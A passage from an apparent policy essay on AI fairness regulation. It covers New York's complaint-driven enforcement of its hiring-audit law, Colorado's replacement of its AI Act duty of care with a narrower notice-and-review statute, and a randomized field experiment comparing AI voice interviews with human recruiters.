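The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had to rely mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain or to create a process for finding unreported violations, so its lack of evidence does not show that violations are rare.

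A defender of demographic parity can fairly say that New York has not tried it, because the law only requires employers to measure it. The results count more against the view that choosing the right criterion is the main task. A criterion written into law has little effect unless somebody can tell which employers it covers and whether they have complied. New York let employers decide whether the law applied to them and then relied on complaints from applicants, who have no way of knowing why a tool ranked them low. This was an institutional failure, and the city could fix part of it without changing the criterion, for example by requiring every large employer to file a statement, even if only to say that it uses no such tool.

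### Colorado's retreat from a duty of care

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, rather than only measure it. The act did not prescribe a fairness metric, so companies would have had to work out for themselves what reasonable care involved.

Colorado's duty of care never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court blocked enforcement while a lawsuit was under way (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which had passed the state's Senate by 34 votes to 1 and its House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law drops the duty (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*,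 2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, said the earlier act "was pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. An organisation must tell people when an automated system will materially influence such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask the organisation to correct false data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a trained person review the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply defer to the system.

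These rights would help the woman in North whose correct claim the benefits office flagged, because a reviewer could read the form and clear her. But she would not learn from them that the model wrongly flags claims from North more often than those from South. Nobody can see a difference between groups in a single file, and the new law does not require anyone to look for one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements.

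A right of review may not win people's trust either. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, from the Max Planck Society, describes research in which a hypothetical right to appeal made benefit recipients only slightly more willing to trust AI in welfare decisions.

Colorado exempts health-care providers from most of the new duties, except in decisions about employment or financial assistance, so a hospital using the cost algorithm would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. The law also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, which might cover a system like Smart Check. State discrimination law still applies in every case, but someone has to notice the discrimination before they can sue. If they do sue, courts must divide the fault between the system's developer and its user.

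Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, his office must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. New York's experience suggests that this is not enough to find out who is complying.

Businesses complain that even the reduced law is unworkable. The attorney general issued draft rules on 6 October 2026 and said that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that a promise of leniency is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine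 warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law's start. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the start date as 1 January 2027.

Estlund would not count any of this against the duty of care as a principle. Legislators found they could not keep it in force, which is a fact about Colorado's politics. Farrelly could answer that the duty protected nobody, because nobody ever had to follow it. Colorado has in effect replaced Valentini's 60% rule with her 1% rule. The danger she saw in the lower figure exists here too, because a company can give every notice on time and truthfully report full compliance while its system rejects one group far more often than another for no good reason.

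Colorado's history provides no evidence about whether a duty of care would have made automated decisions fairer, because the duty failed before any company had to choose a fairness criterion or test a system under it.

### Comparing a system with the people it replaces

These cases are not a random sample of automated systems, so nobody can estimate from published cases how often fairness criteria succeed. Amsterdam gave the journalists its documents as soon as they asked, whereas they had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. France's social security agency confirmed to them that it had never audited its model for bias. An institution that tests its system carefully and publishes the results will therefore have more known faults than one that never looked. Journalists and researchers also have more reason to write about a system that discriminates than about one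 that works.

Evaluations also rarely show how the people a system replaced would have done. New York's audits report only the tool's results. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.8 makes an employer's hiring fairer by this measure if its recruiters used to produce a ratio of 0.6, but less fair if they produced 0.95. Amsterdam did measure its caseworkers' bias on earlier applications, but it then ran the decisive test on new applicants under new conditions.

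Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel avoided this problem in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a field experiment with a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire after assessing the interview and a standardised test.

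The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job a month later, although professional recruiters had expected them to produce worse results. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. In a survey afterwards, about half as many applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview as after a human one.

Because the firm assigned applicants at random, the difference in results must come from the interviews and not from differences between the applicants. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation than anything from Amsterdam or New York. Sen could use it directly, since it compares two arrangements that an employer could adopt. However, it covers only one firm and one type of work. The firm also automated the interviews but left the hiring decisions to people, so the experiment does not show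 what would happen if the AI chose whom to hire.

The firm was also not trying to satisfy a fairness criterion. Total offers can rise while the gap widens between men and women, or between applicants from rich and poor families. The survey shows how fairly applicants felt the interviewer had treated them, which matters in itself, but an applicant sees only her own interview and so cannot report a gap between groups. The black patients whom the cost algorithm ranked too low could not have reported that in a survey either.
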